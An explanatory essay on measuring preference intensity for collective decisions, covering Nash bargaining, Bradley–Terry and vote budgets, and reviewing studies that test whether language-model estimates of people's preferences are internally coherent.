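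Nash derived his bargaining solution from four conditions, which Peitler (2024) sets out in a more general form in *Rational Bargaining*. The solution should leave no way to make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. It should not depend on the units of anyone's utility. It should treat people in symmetrical positions alike, and it should not change when options it did not pick are removed.

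Nash's solution is sensitive to a different error, in the estimated value of no agreement. If the model puts the value of an empty strip to Dora at 0.6 instead of 0, her estimated gains from A, B and C become 0.4, 0.1 and −0.35. C is then ruled out because it appears to leave her worse off than no agreement, and A wins because its product is 0.08 and B's is 0.07. The option with the largest sum stays the same, because the mistake takes 0.6 from every option.

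| Error in one person's estimates | Rule that uses only rankings | Nash's solution | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A positive number multiplies all the values | No effect | No effect | Can change the result |
| Every outcome, including no agreement, gains the same constant | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Only the value of no agreement is wrong | No effect | Can change the result | No effect |
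| The ranking is right but the spacing is wrong | No effect | Can change the result | Can change the result |

Rules based on a median need more than correct rankings but less than correct intensities. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) points out that rankings by expected utility are preserved only under cardinal transformations of the utility function, while rankings by a quantile, such as the median, are preserved under any increasing one. If the model distorted every resident's scores with the same increasing function, the proposal with the highest median score would stay the same. It might change if the model distorted Ana's scores differently from Ben's.

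### Whitfill and Slocum's case for measuring intensity

Companies that train language models face a version of this problem. They often ask people which of two answers to a prompt is better, then train the model to produce the preferred kind. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no method using only such comparisons can always select the model the developer would like best.

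The proof takes two models that differ on two prompts, with each model giving the better answer to one of them. Two developers agree about which answers are better, but one cares mainly about the first prompt and the other about the second. Their comparisons are identical, so any method based on them has to recommend the same model to both developers, and it is wrong for one of them. Collecting more comparisons would not help. The problem does not come from disagreement between people either, since each developer has a single consistent set of preferences. A method could still do well on the preferences people usually have, because the theorem only rules out success on every possible set of preferences.

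Training methods usually fill the gap with the Bradley–Terry model, which infers scores from how often people choose one answer over another. If r(x) and r(y) are the scores of two answers, the model assumes that

probability of choosing x over y = 1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x))).

A large difference in score thus corresponds to a choice that people make almost every time. Whitfill and Slocum object that people also choose almost unanimously when little is at stake. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling error to the same answer with one, just as nearly everyone prefers accurate medical advice to dangerously wrong advice. Because the frequencies are the same, the difference in Bradley–Terry scores is the same for both improvements.

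Whitfill and Slocum measured intensity directly by having five people compare pairs of answers and state how much they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. They collected over 25,000 of these judgments, which took about 6 to 10 percent longer than plain comparisons. They trained one model on the amounts and another on the choices alone. On held-out pairs, the model trained on amounts predicted the amounts with 55.92 percent lower squared error than the other model.

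This is evidence that the amounts contain information that choices lack, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret because the winning model was trained on the same kind of number that the test used. Squared error also penalizes a model for using the wrong unit, even if it correctly predicts which improvements matter more.

Another of their experiments avoids both problems. Participants judged two models that differed on only three prompts, so they could feasibly be asked which model they preferred overall. The method using stated amounts selected a model they liked at least as well as the alternative in 90 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83 percent for the method using only choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the method using amounts did so 92 percent of the time and the other 33 percent. Participants gave their overall preference separately and neither method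 used it, so this is a held-out test of whether the intensities lead to better decisions.

Ordinary accuracy can hide the difference between training with stated amounts and training without them. After full-scale training, the model trained with amounts favoured the human-preferred answer in 51.6 percent of cases, and the model trained without them did so in 51.1 percent. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each case by the stated amount, the figures were 56.7 and 52.8 percent. The model trained with amounts did worse than the other on matters of style but better where one answer was substantively better.

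Nobody paid anything in these experiments, as Whitfill and Slocum note, so the 56 percent concerns what people say they would pay. Their method also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a person however much they have already spent. And they divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation, which puts everyone on a similar scale but removes any difference in how much people care overall.

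A score that ignores units would make tests like the 56 percent one easier to interpret. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Pearson distance correlation, which is the correlation between the true and estimated absolute differences in utility across pairs of outcomes. A positive affine transformation of the utilities leaves it unchanged. For Dora, the true differences over the three pairs are 0.3, 0.75 and 0.45, and the estimated ones are 0.7, 0.75 and 0.05. The correlation is about 0.25, although the model ranks every pair correctly, and Eli's is about the same.

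But the calculation needs true utilities. Kaufmann and colleagues could supply them for synthetic data, though they acknowledge that real datasets generally lack them. A town would have to use residents' own answers about intensity instead, and the score would be only as reliable as those answers.

### What choice frequencies can reveal

There is a serious reply to Whitfill and Slocum's objection to Bradley–Terry. People waver, and how much they waver may show how close two options are. Rearranging the Bradley–Terry formula gives

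r(x) − r(y) = ln[p / (1 − p)],

where p is the probability of choosing x. Suppose Ana picks the park over the clinic 86 percent of the time, and the clinic over the car park 95 percent of the time. The differences in score are 1.82 and 2.94, so the clinic lies 62 percent of the way from the car park to the park. This is cardinal information, and it comes from nothing but repeated choices between certain outcomes.

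The assumption can also be tested. The two differences add up to 4.76, so Ana should pick the park over the car park about 99 percent of the time. If she does so only 90 percent of the time, the model is wrong about her. The exact shape of the noise matters little here, since replacing the Bradley–Terry curve with a normal distribution moves the clinic only from 62 to 60. The shape matters more for very lopsided choices, where distinguishing 99 percent from 99.9 percent would take hundreds of repetitions.

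A more basic assumption is that the noise is symmetrical. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that without some assumption about noise, choice frequencies don't even reveal which of two options has the higher average utility. In its example, someone whose attitude to risk varies from one occasion to the next chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of 20. They take the sure payment 60 percent of the time, even though the gamble has slightly higher utility on average. The gamble is worse by at most 0.83 units of utility when they feel cautious, but it can be better by as much as 2.31 when they feel bold.

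Inferring intensities from how consistently people choose also assumes that consistency depends only on how far apart the options are in value. An old counterexample from the psychologist Amos Tversky is a choice between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus one dollar. Almost everyone takes the extra dollar because the comparison is easy, so the choice frequencies imply an enormous difference in utility, even though the options differ by only a dollar.

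In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) had people choose between goods with several features, between lotteries, and between delayed payments, and repeated some of the problems. Participants were 15 percentage points more likely to choose differently when a problem was repeated if its tradeoffs were among the hardest rather than the easiest. Closeness in value and differences between people could not fully account for this. Ana may therefore waver between the park and the clinic because fresh air is hard to weigh against medical care, even if her utilities for the two are far apart.

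Most datasets also contain only one or two answers from each of many people, which researchers pool. Si (2026) points out in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that if 60 percent of choices favour A, everyone may choose A with probability 0.6, or 60 percent of people may always choose it. The choices are evidence of how close the options are for an individual only in the first case.

Si gives an example from an experiment on snacks. KitKat beat M&M's in 84 percent of choices, M&M's beat fruit snacks in 58 percent, and KitKat beat fruit snacks in only 61 percent. If frequency tracked a single scale of utility, the last figure would have to exceed 84. One could conclude that KitKats and fruit snacks are hard to compare. But a population of people who never waver reproduces all three figures exactly:

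| Share of people | Fixed ranking |
|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks |
| 23% | Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's |

In this population, the frequencies show how many people hold each ranking, not how strongly they hold it. In the two experiments Si reanalysed, differences between people were enough to explain the violations. This is compatible with Shubatt and Yang's result, which concerns people contradicting themselves, but it means that pooled data can't show which explanation is right without further work.

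Even if Bradley–Terry describes every individual perfectly, pooled frequencies do not determine total utility. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the curve linking utility to choice flattens at the ends, so a very strong preference moves the frequencies barely more than a fairly strong one. Suppose two-thirds of a town's residents prefer the park to the clinic by 1.05 units and one-third prefer the clinic by 4. The first group picks the park 74 percent of the time and the second picks it 2 percent of the time, so the park and the clinic each get half the choices. A town where everybody is indifferent would produce the same split, but in the divided town the clinic is worth 0.63 units more than the park on average.

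Halpern and colleagues also report how much average utility can be lost this way. Let η measure how reliably people choose the option they value more. If each person makes one comparison and η is large, then for every rule there are cases in which the best option has about η/2 times the average utility of what the rule selects. So the loss can grow as people become more consistent, because without some inconsistency their choices reveal only how they rank the options, not how strongly they prefer one to another.

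### Evidence that bears on intensity directly

The town has better ways to check whether 60 is right for the clinic than counting how often Ana changes her mind. These methods differ in what they assume about her and in whether they allow comparison with her neighbours.

| What Ana does | What the method assumes | Can the town compare her with Ben? |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses between a sure outcome and a lottery | She follows expected utility and takes the probabilities at face value | No, not without a further convention |
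| Says which of two improvements is larger | She can judge differences as well as outcomes | Only if both mean the same by "much better" |
| Divides a fixed budget of votes among issues | She buys votes in proportion to how much she cares | In their priorities, but not in how much they care overall |
| Chooses while a computer times her | She answers faster when the difference in value is larger | To some extent, after correcting for their usual speed |

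Lotteries have the closest connection to the definition of cardinal utility. Offering Dora and Eli a choice between B for certain and a fifty–fifty lottery between A and C would expose the error in their estimates, which no choice among A, B and C themselves could reveal. The lottery is truly worth 0.625 to Dora and 0.6 to Eli, so both would rather have B, but the model's estimate of 0.3 for B implies that both would take the lottery.

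The weakness is that people do not treat probabilities as expected utility theory requires, and how they depart from it depends on the question. When people state the sure sum that they consider as good as a lottery, they seem to give small probabilities too much weight. When Shubatt and Yang instead asked people to state the probability that would make a lottery as good as a sure sum, they seemed to give small probabilities too little weight.

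Their explanation is that people's answers drift towards the middle of the available range when a comparison is hard. If so, Ana might answer 80 when asked what chance of the park would be as good as the clinic, even if her utility for the clinic is 90. Asking her to choose between the clinic and one lottery at a time should reduce this problem, since their model predicts noise in such choices but no systematic bias.

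Comparisons of differences don't involve probabilities. The town could ask Dora whether going from C to B would be a bigger improvement than going from B to A. The true steps are 0.45 and 0.3, and the estimated ones are 0.05 and 0.7, so her answer would again expose the error. One answer only shows whether B lies above or below the midpoint between A and C. But Kaufmann and colleagues note that a full ranking of differences can, under reasonable assumptions, determine a utility function up to the choice of zero and unit.

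A simpler version asks people to mark each preference as strong or weak. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) takes "strong" to mean that the difference in utility exceeds a fixed threshold, and points out that many preference datasets already contain such labels. The model uses the same threshold for everyone, so if Ben calls every preference strong and Ana rarely does, it will estimate that Ben's preferences are more intense, even if the two only use the word differently.

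A vote budget limits how many issues people can express strong feelings about. In *Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024), some participants received 100 credits to spend on votes for or against ten American policies. One vote on an issue costs 1 credit, two cost 4, three cost 9, and so on. Someone who wants the greatest benefit from her votes, and who thinks each vote is equally likely to matter, buys votes on each issue in proportion to how much she cares about it. If she cares about two issues in the ratio 4 to 3 and about nothing else, she buys 8 votes on the first and 6 on the second, which costs 64 + 36 = 100 credits.

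Cavaillé and colleagues randomly assigned 3,551 Americans to this method, to ordinary rating scales, or to rating scales with an added question about how important each issue was to them. They gave participants chances to act on their opinions. Participants entered a draw for $100 prizes and could pledge part of any winnings to groups on either side of the gun control and immigration debates. Four months later, some could comment on abortion and minimum-wage bills, and the researchers passed these comments on to Senate committees.

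Votes predicted donations better than ratings did. Many people gave gun control the strongest possible support on the rating scale, including people who then donated nothing, whereas the vote budget separated those who would donate from those who would not. In the later tasks, votes were at least twice as strongly related to behaviour as ratings were, though the samples were smaller and the estimates less certain. The importance question helped less consistently. However, the researchers lost 10 percent of the data with the vote budget, compared with 4 percent with the other methods, and its results were about as noisy relative to the signal as theirs.

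This is good evidence that vote budgets capture something about intensity, because donations take money and letters take effort. But vote budgets don't measure the intensity of different residents' preferences on a common scale. A resident who cares ten times as much about both issues, in the same ratio of 4 to 3, would also buy 8 and 6 votes, because her budget is no larger. Cavaillé and colleagues themselves ask whether two people who both cast three votes for a proposal care about it equally.

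The votes are also harder to interpret if they affect a real decision. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) cites a proof by Lalley and Weyl that quadratic pricing leads to the outcome with the highest total utility when everyone agrees on the probability that one more vote will change the result. If Ana thinks the clinic is certain to win but the park is in doubt, she may spend her credits on the park even if she cares more about the clinic.

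Response times might be the easiest evidence to collect, since an online interview can record them without asking anything extra. People choose faster when the options are further apart in value. In the example of the gamble and the sure payment, the person would choose the gamble unusually fast when in a bold mood, which would reveal that the noise is lopsided. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if, for every time limit, the person is at least as likely to have chosen x as y by then, x has at least as high an average utility as y, whatever the shape of the noise.

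If the noise is symmetrical, a researcher can also use response times to tell which of two differences is larger. Suppose Ana picks the park over the clinic with probability p. Among the occasions when she picks the park, the researcher finds the response time at the (1 − p)/p percentile, which is the 25th percentile if p is 0.8. By symmetry, Ana takes this long when the difference she perceives is exactly twice its average, so a shorter time means a larger average difference. If this time is 5 seconds for the park over the clinic, and the time found the same way for the clinic over the car park is 3 seconds, then the step from car park to clinic is larger and the clinic belongs above 50.

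Response times can also make an easy choice look like an intense preference. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) warn of this in *Time is Knowledge* with the example of the trip to Paris, where people take the extra dollar quickly as well as consistently. Shubatt and Yang likewise found that hard tradeoffs slow people down. Response times are therefore most informative when Ana's choices are about equally complicated.

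Comparing response times between people requires a correction for speed, since Ben may simply read more slowly. Kaufmann and colleagues' method compares response times only within one person or a group of similar people. Benkert and colleagues go further and adjust each person's times using a baseline question. They used response times from a survey to test whether extra income adds less to happiness as income rises. The data were consistent with this and clearly inconsistent with the opposite. But they caution that a baseline question can't correct for one group finding the main question more confusing than another does.

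### Comparing one person's intensities with another's

Even perfect evidence about Ana and about Ben would not give the town a way to weigh one against the other. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) discuss an example in which five children face two options. With x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. With y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. Four of the five prefer x, and any rule based only on rankings of x and y must treat this choice the same way as a choice about ice cream with the same rankings.

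Lotteries help if they include other outcomes. Each of the four healthy children would presumably refuse even a small risk of death for one more toy, so 1,000 toys might be worth 0.999 on a scale where their own death is 0 and 1,001 toys is 1. Such choices fix the proportions within each child's scale. To add utilities across people, Peitler and Schlag set each person's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1, a rule they derive from conditions on how a fair planner should behave.

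The answer then depends on which outcomes the scale covers. If it covers only x and y, each healthy child's scale runs from 1,000 toys to 1,001, and x wins by 4 to 1. If it covers every child's possible death, y wins by 4.996 to 4. The town's scale is also narrow, because it gives each resident's favourite proposal 100 and their least favourite 0. A resident whose life may depend on the clinic therefore has the same range as one who would like a shorter walk to the car. Extending the scale to outcomes that matter to everyone, such as serious illness or losing a home, would show the difference between them, but the town would have to choose those outcomes.

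Money is another common unit. Peitler notes that adding utilities without rescaling makes sense if the numbers have an absolute meaning, such as willingness to pay. But residents with more money would then count for more.

*Compromise by "Multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) also builds a common scale, but from rankings alone. It scores a policy for each of two people by the share of all possible policies that the person considers no better, and then chooses the policy whose lower score is highest. The theory covers a continuous range of policies, but the same idea applied to Dora and Eli picks B, because A and C are each somebody's last choice. A model that gets the rankings right will also get these scores right. But the scores measure only a policy's position in a ranking, so B would win even if it were worth only 0.3 to both. They also depend on which policies are listed, so adding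 several near-identical car parks would raise the clinic's score for Ana without any change in how she feels.

Nash's solution needs none of these conventions, and evidence about each resident separately is enough. If a model shrinks one group's utilities by a constant factor, including their gains over disagreement, Nash's solution gives the same answer as before, while a sum gives that group less weight. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) shows that rescaling one group's utilities can change which option has the highest average even though nobody's choices change.

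## Whether the imputed numbers agree with one another

Lotteries, vote budgets and timed choices all take up residents' time, but the town can also check the model without contacting anyone, by asking it about the same preference in two ways. If Ana's preferences follow expected utility, a value of 60 for the clinic means that she finds it as good as a 60 percent chance of the park and a 40 percent chance of the car park. The town can therefore open a new conversation and ask the model what chance of the park, with the car park otherwise, would be as good for Ana as the clinic. If the model answers 85 percent, at least one of its two answers is wrong.

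The answers are coherent if a single utility function could have produced them all. Testing this requires no human data because the utility function determines how the answers must fit together.

### Two ways of asking for the same amount

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested coherence using amounts of money. They gave a model a short description of what someone wants, such as a low fare above all else, and asked it two kinds of question. In an item question, the model estimates the most this person would pay for a particular flight. In an offer-pair question, it is given two flights with their prices and estimates how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. The answer is positive if the person prefers the second flight at the listed prices, because its price could rise before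 they became indifferent, and negative if they prefer the first.

The test assumes that an offer is worth the value of the item minus its price, which economists call quasi-linear utility. If the first offer is item x at price p and the second is item y at price q, the answer to the offer-pair question should be

[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p].

Suppose the model estimates that a person would pay at most $200 for one flight and $260 for another, and the list prices are $180 and $220. By these estimates, the first offer leaves the person $20 better off and the second leaves them $40 better off, so the second is better by $20. But when the model compares the offers directly, it gives −$30, meaning that the second flight would have to be $30 cheaper to be as good as the first. The two results differ by $50, and a booking program would buy the second flight if it relied on the maximum prices but the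 first if it relied on the direct comparison.

Ford and colleagues apply both this cross-format test and a path test, which uses only offer-pair questions. If two flights differ in both duration and airline, the researcher can insert an intermediate flight that differs from the first only in duration. The answers for the two steps should add up to the answer for the direct comparison, because the value of the intermediate flight cancels out. If the answers for the steps are +$10 and −$15, they add up to −$5, so a direct answer of −$30 is inconsistent with them by $25.

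To measure overall agreement, the researchers find the item values that come closest to fitting all the answers and report how far the answers are from those values (the root mean squared error). In the example with the $50 conflict, the best values are about $217 and $243, and each of the three answers is off by about $17. These values favour the first flight by about $13 and show no sign of the conflict. Fitting a utility function to a model's answers always produces a consistent set of values like this, however badly the answers conflict.

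The remaining error is also a minimum for how far the averaged answers are from any person's real values, if those values satisfy the equation. The real values are then one of the sets the researchers could have chosen, and no set fits the answers better than the one they chose.

### Conflicts in six models

The audit covered flights, apartments and hotels, with three descriptions of a person's priorities for each. Six models answered 300 questions 15 times each, in separate conversations. Averaging the 15 answers removes most of the random variation, so most of the remaining conflicts are persistent.

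The table gives the remaining error as a share of the average listed price. Two results "conflict" if they differ by too much to be due to chance, by the usual 95 percent standard, and "reverse" if each clearly favours a different offer.

| Model | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | Cross-format conflicts | Cross-format reversals | Path conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% | 68.8% |
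| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% | 38.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% | 6.2% |

Ford and colleagues also tested whether one utility function could explain all of each model's answers for each of the nine descriptions. Five models failed for all nine, and Qwen failed for four. Qwen also has the fewest conflicts, but its errors for flights and hotels are the largest in the table. Its answers vary more from one call to the next, which makes it harder to rule out chance as the cause of a conflict. Counting conflicts therefore favours noisy models, and anyone using the count to choose a model should also look at the size of the errors.

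The hotel figures call for some caution because the rooms differed only in star rating and the offers included a half-star room at $1,000 a night. The fit was also less able to accommodate conflicts, since it had three free values for 23 questions per description, compared with 19 for 38 questions about flights. Ford and colleagues don't treat the difference between domains as a controlled comparison.

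For flights, the remaining error is only $8 to $18, which matters when two options are close but would rarely matter if one were $100 better than the other. Five of Claude Opus 4.8's six cross-format reversals were among its 18 flight comparisons, so in more than a quarter of those comparisons, the flight it favoured depended on how the question was asked.

The researchers also divided four gradual changes, such as a longer flight, into smaller and smaller steps. GPT-OSS's total for the steps differed from its direct answer for the whole change by an average of 8 percent of the price with two steps and 36 percent with 16. Claude's difference rose from 6 to 17 percent. Four cases are too few to establish how the error grows, but all six models did worse with 8 or 16 steps than with two. A town that valued a park by adding up the trees, the benches and the playground could get a very different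 figure from one that asked about the whole park.

Some conflicts could come from the equation rather than the model, because the equation leaves out budgets. Suppose someone values two flights at $230 and $290 but can't spend more than $250. Her maximum prices are $230 and $250, a difference of $20. But if both flights cost $180, she would pay up to $60 more for the better one, since $240 is within her budget. She would fail the cross-format test by $40 despite being consistent. This is probably a bigger concern for apartments at over $2,000 a month than for flights.

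The vagueness of the descriptions is a weaker excuse. Many different people could call a low fare their main priority, and a model might answer with an average over all of them. But averages obey the same equation, because the average difference between two values equals the difference between their averages. (Medians don't always obey it, so a model that gave the amount for a typical person could fail the test even if it understood the population well.)

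### A water-quality vote

Other coherence tests check only whether an answer moves in the right direction. For example, support for a policy should fall as its price rises. A scope test checks whether people value a larger amount of something at least as much as a smaller amount included in it.

Alexander and Kling applied tests of both kinds using a published survey about rivers in the American Midwest and South. The survey asks households to vote on policies that would improve water quality in return for an annual tax lasting five years. Six models voted yes or no on nine policies, at ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000 and three levels of household income. Each model voted ten times on each combination, for a total of 16,200 votes. Alexander and Kling defined a model's willingness to pay as the lowest tax at which fewer than half its votes were yes.

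The models acted as advisers to a four-person household, not as members of one. Alexander and Kling chose this role because a person may fail a scope test because of cognitive limits, whereas an adviser who recommends paying less for strictly more has made a mistake.

At an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times on the policies for single watersheds, even at $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87 percent of the time at $3,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the price when the policy concerned a distant watershed but voted yes at almost any price for the household's own. Only the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, had clear demand curves. Their yes votes fell to zero and 8 percent, respectively, at the highest tax. Alexander and Kling did not swap the order of "yes" and "no" in the prompt, so a general tendency to say yes could explain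 some of the flat curves.

There were three tests of scope and location:

- Raising all water to a high standard includes everything that raising it to a lower standard does, so it should be worth at least as much. The models violated this only once, by an amount within the range of chance.
- A distant watershed should be worth less than the household's own. This held in all 33 comparisons that could be scored.
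- The whole region contains the household's watershed and much more, so improving it should be worth at least as much. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every scored comparison, but Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed five of eight between them. In the clearest failure, Sonnet 4.5's votes implied $919 a year for the region and $1,620 for the local part of it.

In 69 scored comparisons, willingness to pay never fell as income rose. But the price test has to come first, because a model that votes yes at every price produces no figure below $3,000 on either side of a comparison, so it can't fail most of these tests.

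Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every theoretical test that could be scored, yet Sonnet 5's values averaged about four times the human ones and Terra's about six times. For a modest improvement to the local watershed, the human average was $316 a year, compared with $1,155 for Sonnet 5 and $1,623 for Terra. The models' values also rose with income much faster than people's usually do. The human figures are survey estimates, not a ground truth, and an adviser might have good reasons to recommend paying more than people say they would. But a town that used these models to estimate what residents would say they'd pay would get figures that were far too high, and none of the theoretical tests would have revealed the error.

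All the comparisons would still hold if every value were multiplied by four, and even a crude rule can satisfy them. A program could vote yes to any tax below 1 percent of income for a distant watershed, 2 percent for the local one and 3 percent for the region, and raise each limit by half for the higher standard. It would pass the tests for price, scope, location and income without weighing anything. Alexander and Kling acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish such a rule from real judgement.

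The older models' answers were also inconsistent across question formats. When Alexander and Kling asked Haiku for the highest acceptable tax instead of a vote, its typical answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, even though it had voted yes at $3,000 every time for a household with a lower income. Its answers were 2.8 times as high when it was allowed to reason before naming an amount.

### Whether agents act on the preferences they state

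Some systems use simulated residents to produce more than numbers. In Zhou's planning system, for instance, resident agents discuss a land-use plan before the planner revises it. An agent that describes itself as firmly opposed to a car park should argue firmly against one in that discussion.

Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, examined this with nine small open models, the largest with 12 billion parameters. They gave each agent a demographic profile and asked it, alone, to rate its opinion on a topic from 1 to 5 and to report how open it was to changing its mind. The topics ranged from taxes to Coca-Cola versus Pepsi. Pairs of agents then discussed the topic, and another language model scored their agreement from 1 to 5. The researchers took six predictions from theories of human attitudes and persuasion.

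| Prediction | Models that passed |
|---|---|
| Agents with more similar opinions agree more | 5 of 9 |
| More open-minded pairs agree more | 7 of 9 |
| Telling agents to take a firm stance brings similar pairs together and drives opposed pairs apart | 1 of 9 |
| Pairs who share a dislike agree as much as pairs who share a liking | 0 of 9 |
| If opinions are identical, a more contentious topic makes no difference | 0 of 9 |
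| Opposed pairs agree least when they are least open-minded | 1 of 9 |

Gemma-3-12B, for example, showed a sensible pattern overall, with its average agreement score falling from 3.76 for agents with identical opinions to 1.90 for those with opposite ones. But two agents who both strongly liked something scored about 4.8, while two who both strongly disliked it scored only about 2.6. If residents' agents behaved like this, a meeting of people united against the car park would appear divided.

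These failures are less conclusive than the ones in Ford and colleagues' audit. The expectation that a shared dislike unites people as much as a shared liking comes from psychological theory, and no utility function requires it. Mooney and colleagues did not run people through the same procedure, so we don't know whether people would pass. Some of the gap may come from the model that scored the conversations. The tested models are also much smaller than the best current ones.

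Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested three open models of around 30 billion parameters on standard tasks that measure concern for other people and the environment. The models then played games in which these concerns competed with their own earnings. With no instructions about what to value, all three gave about equal weight to their own money and the other party's in the standard tasks, but almost no weight to the other player's earnings in the games. The difference remained in the final round, when there were no later rounds to plan for. A simulated resident's questionnaire answers may therefore be a poor guide to how it will bargain.

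### Planting preferences and trying to recover them

In a recovery test, researchers give a simulated person known preferences, collect that person's choices, and check whether the estimation method can recover the preferences from those choices.

Abels and colleagues planted 23 sets of preferences in their three models. They described each set in words, as a user might, and did not state the numbers. The utility function behind them was

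U = {m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + gE} / 10,

where X is the agent's own earnings, Y is the other player's, and E is the environmental result. The weights m, q and g cover money, the gap between the players and the environment, and a is the share of the concern for money that goes to the other player. The sizes of m, q and g add up to 1. The method estimated the weights from the models' choices while allowing for short-sighted planning, habit and random slips.

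The recovered values correlated with the planted ones at 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games and 0.83 in the standard tasks. These correlations are high partly because the method could easily separate the extremes. In the games, it estimated planted weights on money of 0 and 1 as 0.09 and 0.98 on average. But it estimated weights of one-third and one-half as 0.47 and 0.48, so it barely distinguished them. The town needs this kind of distinction when it asks whether the clinic is worth 50 or 60 to Ana, so a recovery test for the town should include many people with intermediate values.

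Recovery may be poor because the method misread the choices or because the model didn't follow its instructions. In one game about managing a shared resource, agents told to care only about the environment had an average recovered weight of 0.42 instead of 1. To separate the two causes, Abels and colleagues fixed the weights at their planted values and re-estimated everything else. This made predictions of new choices worse in every game. So at least some of the gap seems to come from models choosing differently from what their instructions implied. An agent given a resident's priorities in a prompt may therefore fail to act on them.

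A simple program can avoid the problem by making choices directly from a formula. *From Weights to Words* (2026) simulates participants this way, with the same type of random noise in their choices that the estimation method assumes. If the method fails on these participants, it is very unlikely to work on real people. But success shows only that the method works when its assumptions are true, and Ana may not choose according to the formula.

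Even under these favourable conditions, recovery can be poor:

- *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports an overall correlation of 0.63 between planted and recovered values for a utility function with seven parameters. The method generally had most trouble with the exponents that determine the function's curvature. Curvature affects the spacing between outcomes, so these errors could leave a ranking intact while distorting its intensities.
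- *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) planted weights on five features of images. For a user who valued all five equally, the recovered weights had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the planted ones, where 1 means identical proportions. That sounds close, but weights of 43 percent on one feature and about 14 percent on each of the others would also score 0.87.
- *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) matched simulated users to their planted preferences far more often than chance would, yet still assigned roughly half of them the preferences of another user.

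The last result would be serious for a town, because swapping Ana's and Ben's rows misrepresents both of them but leaves the totals unchanged. No coherence test would detect the swap, since each row is still consistent.

### What a contradiction shows

If Ana has a utility function of the assumed kind and two results contradict each other, at least one answer behind them is wrong, but the test can't show which. In the flight example, the maximum prices may be right and the direct comparison wrong, or the reverse, or all three answers may be somewhat off. The size of the contradiction sets a minimum for the error, but a model without contradictions could still be wrong by any amount. For example, if a model gave every resident 100 for the park, 50 for the clinic and 0 for the car park, its answers would never contradict each other.

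The town could also easily make the numbers agree by the way it collects them. If it asked only for maximum prices and calculated every comparison from them, no two figures would ever conflict. If it asked all its questions in one conversation, the model could make later answers fit earlier ones. Ford and colleagues asked each question in a separate conversation, so agreement between the answers would have meant more.

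A harder objection is that people contradict themselves too. The student whom Lichtenstein interviewed always chose bet B but set a higher price on bet A. A model that predicted all of his answers correctly would therefore fail the cross-format test.

People also fail a human version of the path test. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015), in *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality*, asked about a package of water-quality improvements and about its four parts, each valued as an addition to the ones before. The values of the parts should have added up to the value of the whole, but they came to about three times as much. Researchers disagree about how much can be concluded about people from this result. Whitehead, in *A replication of willingness-to-pay estimates*, reanalysed the data with three other statistical methods and found no significant difference with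 two of them. Whitehead (2024) corrected a mistake that Desvousges and colleagues had identified, and reports that this did not change the conclusions. Bishop and Boyle (2021), in *On Adding-Up as a Validity Criterion for Stated-Preference Studies*, accept that the test follows from standard theory but argue that it raises practical issues.

Economists have had a similar argument about why people seem to ignore scope. *Contingent Valuation Surveys* recounts how researchers in the field blamed badly designed surveys, such as those in which respondents mistook the good for a larger or smaller one, rather than basic limits on human thinking. The research on rankings that Ford and colleagues cite finds that people's circular preferences occur mostly among options of nearly equal value, and that gross violations are rare once the analysis allows for noise. Human inconsistency therefore doesn't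 excuse every contradiction a model produces.

The strength of the objection depends on what the estimate is for. If the model is supposed to predict what Ana would say in a particular format, estimates that contradict each other across formats may be accurate. But the town would then have to choose a format and defend the choice, because its rule adds up one number per proposal and Ana's answers don't supply a single number. If the model is supposed to judge what would be good for Ana, as an adviser or trustee does, her inconsistency doesn't justify inconsistency in the model's estimates.

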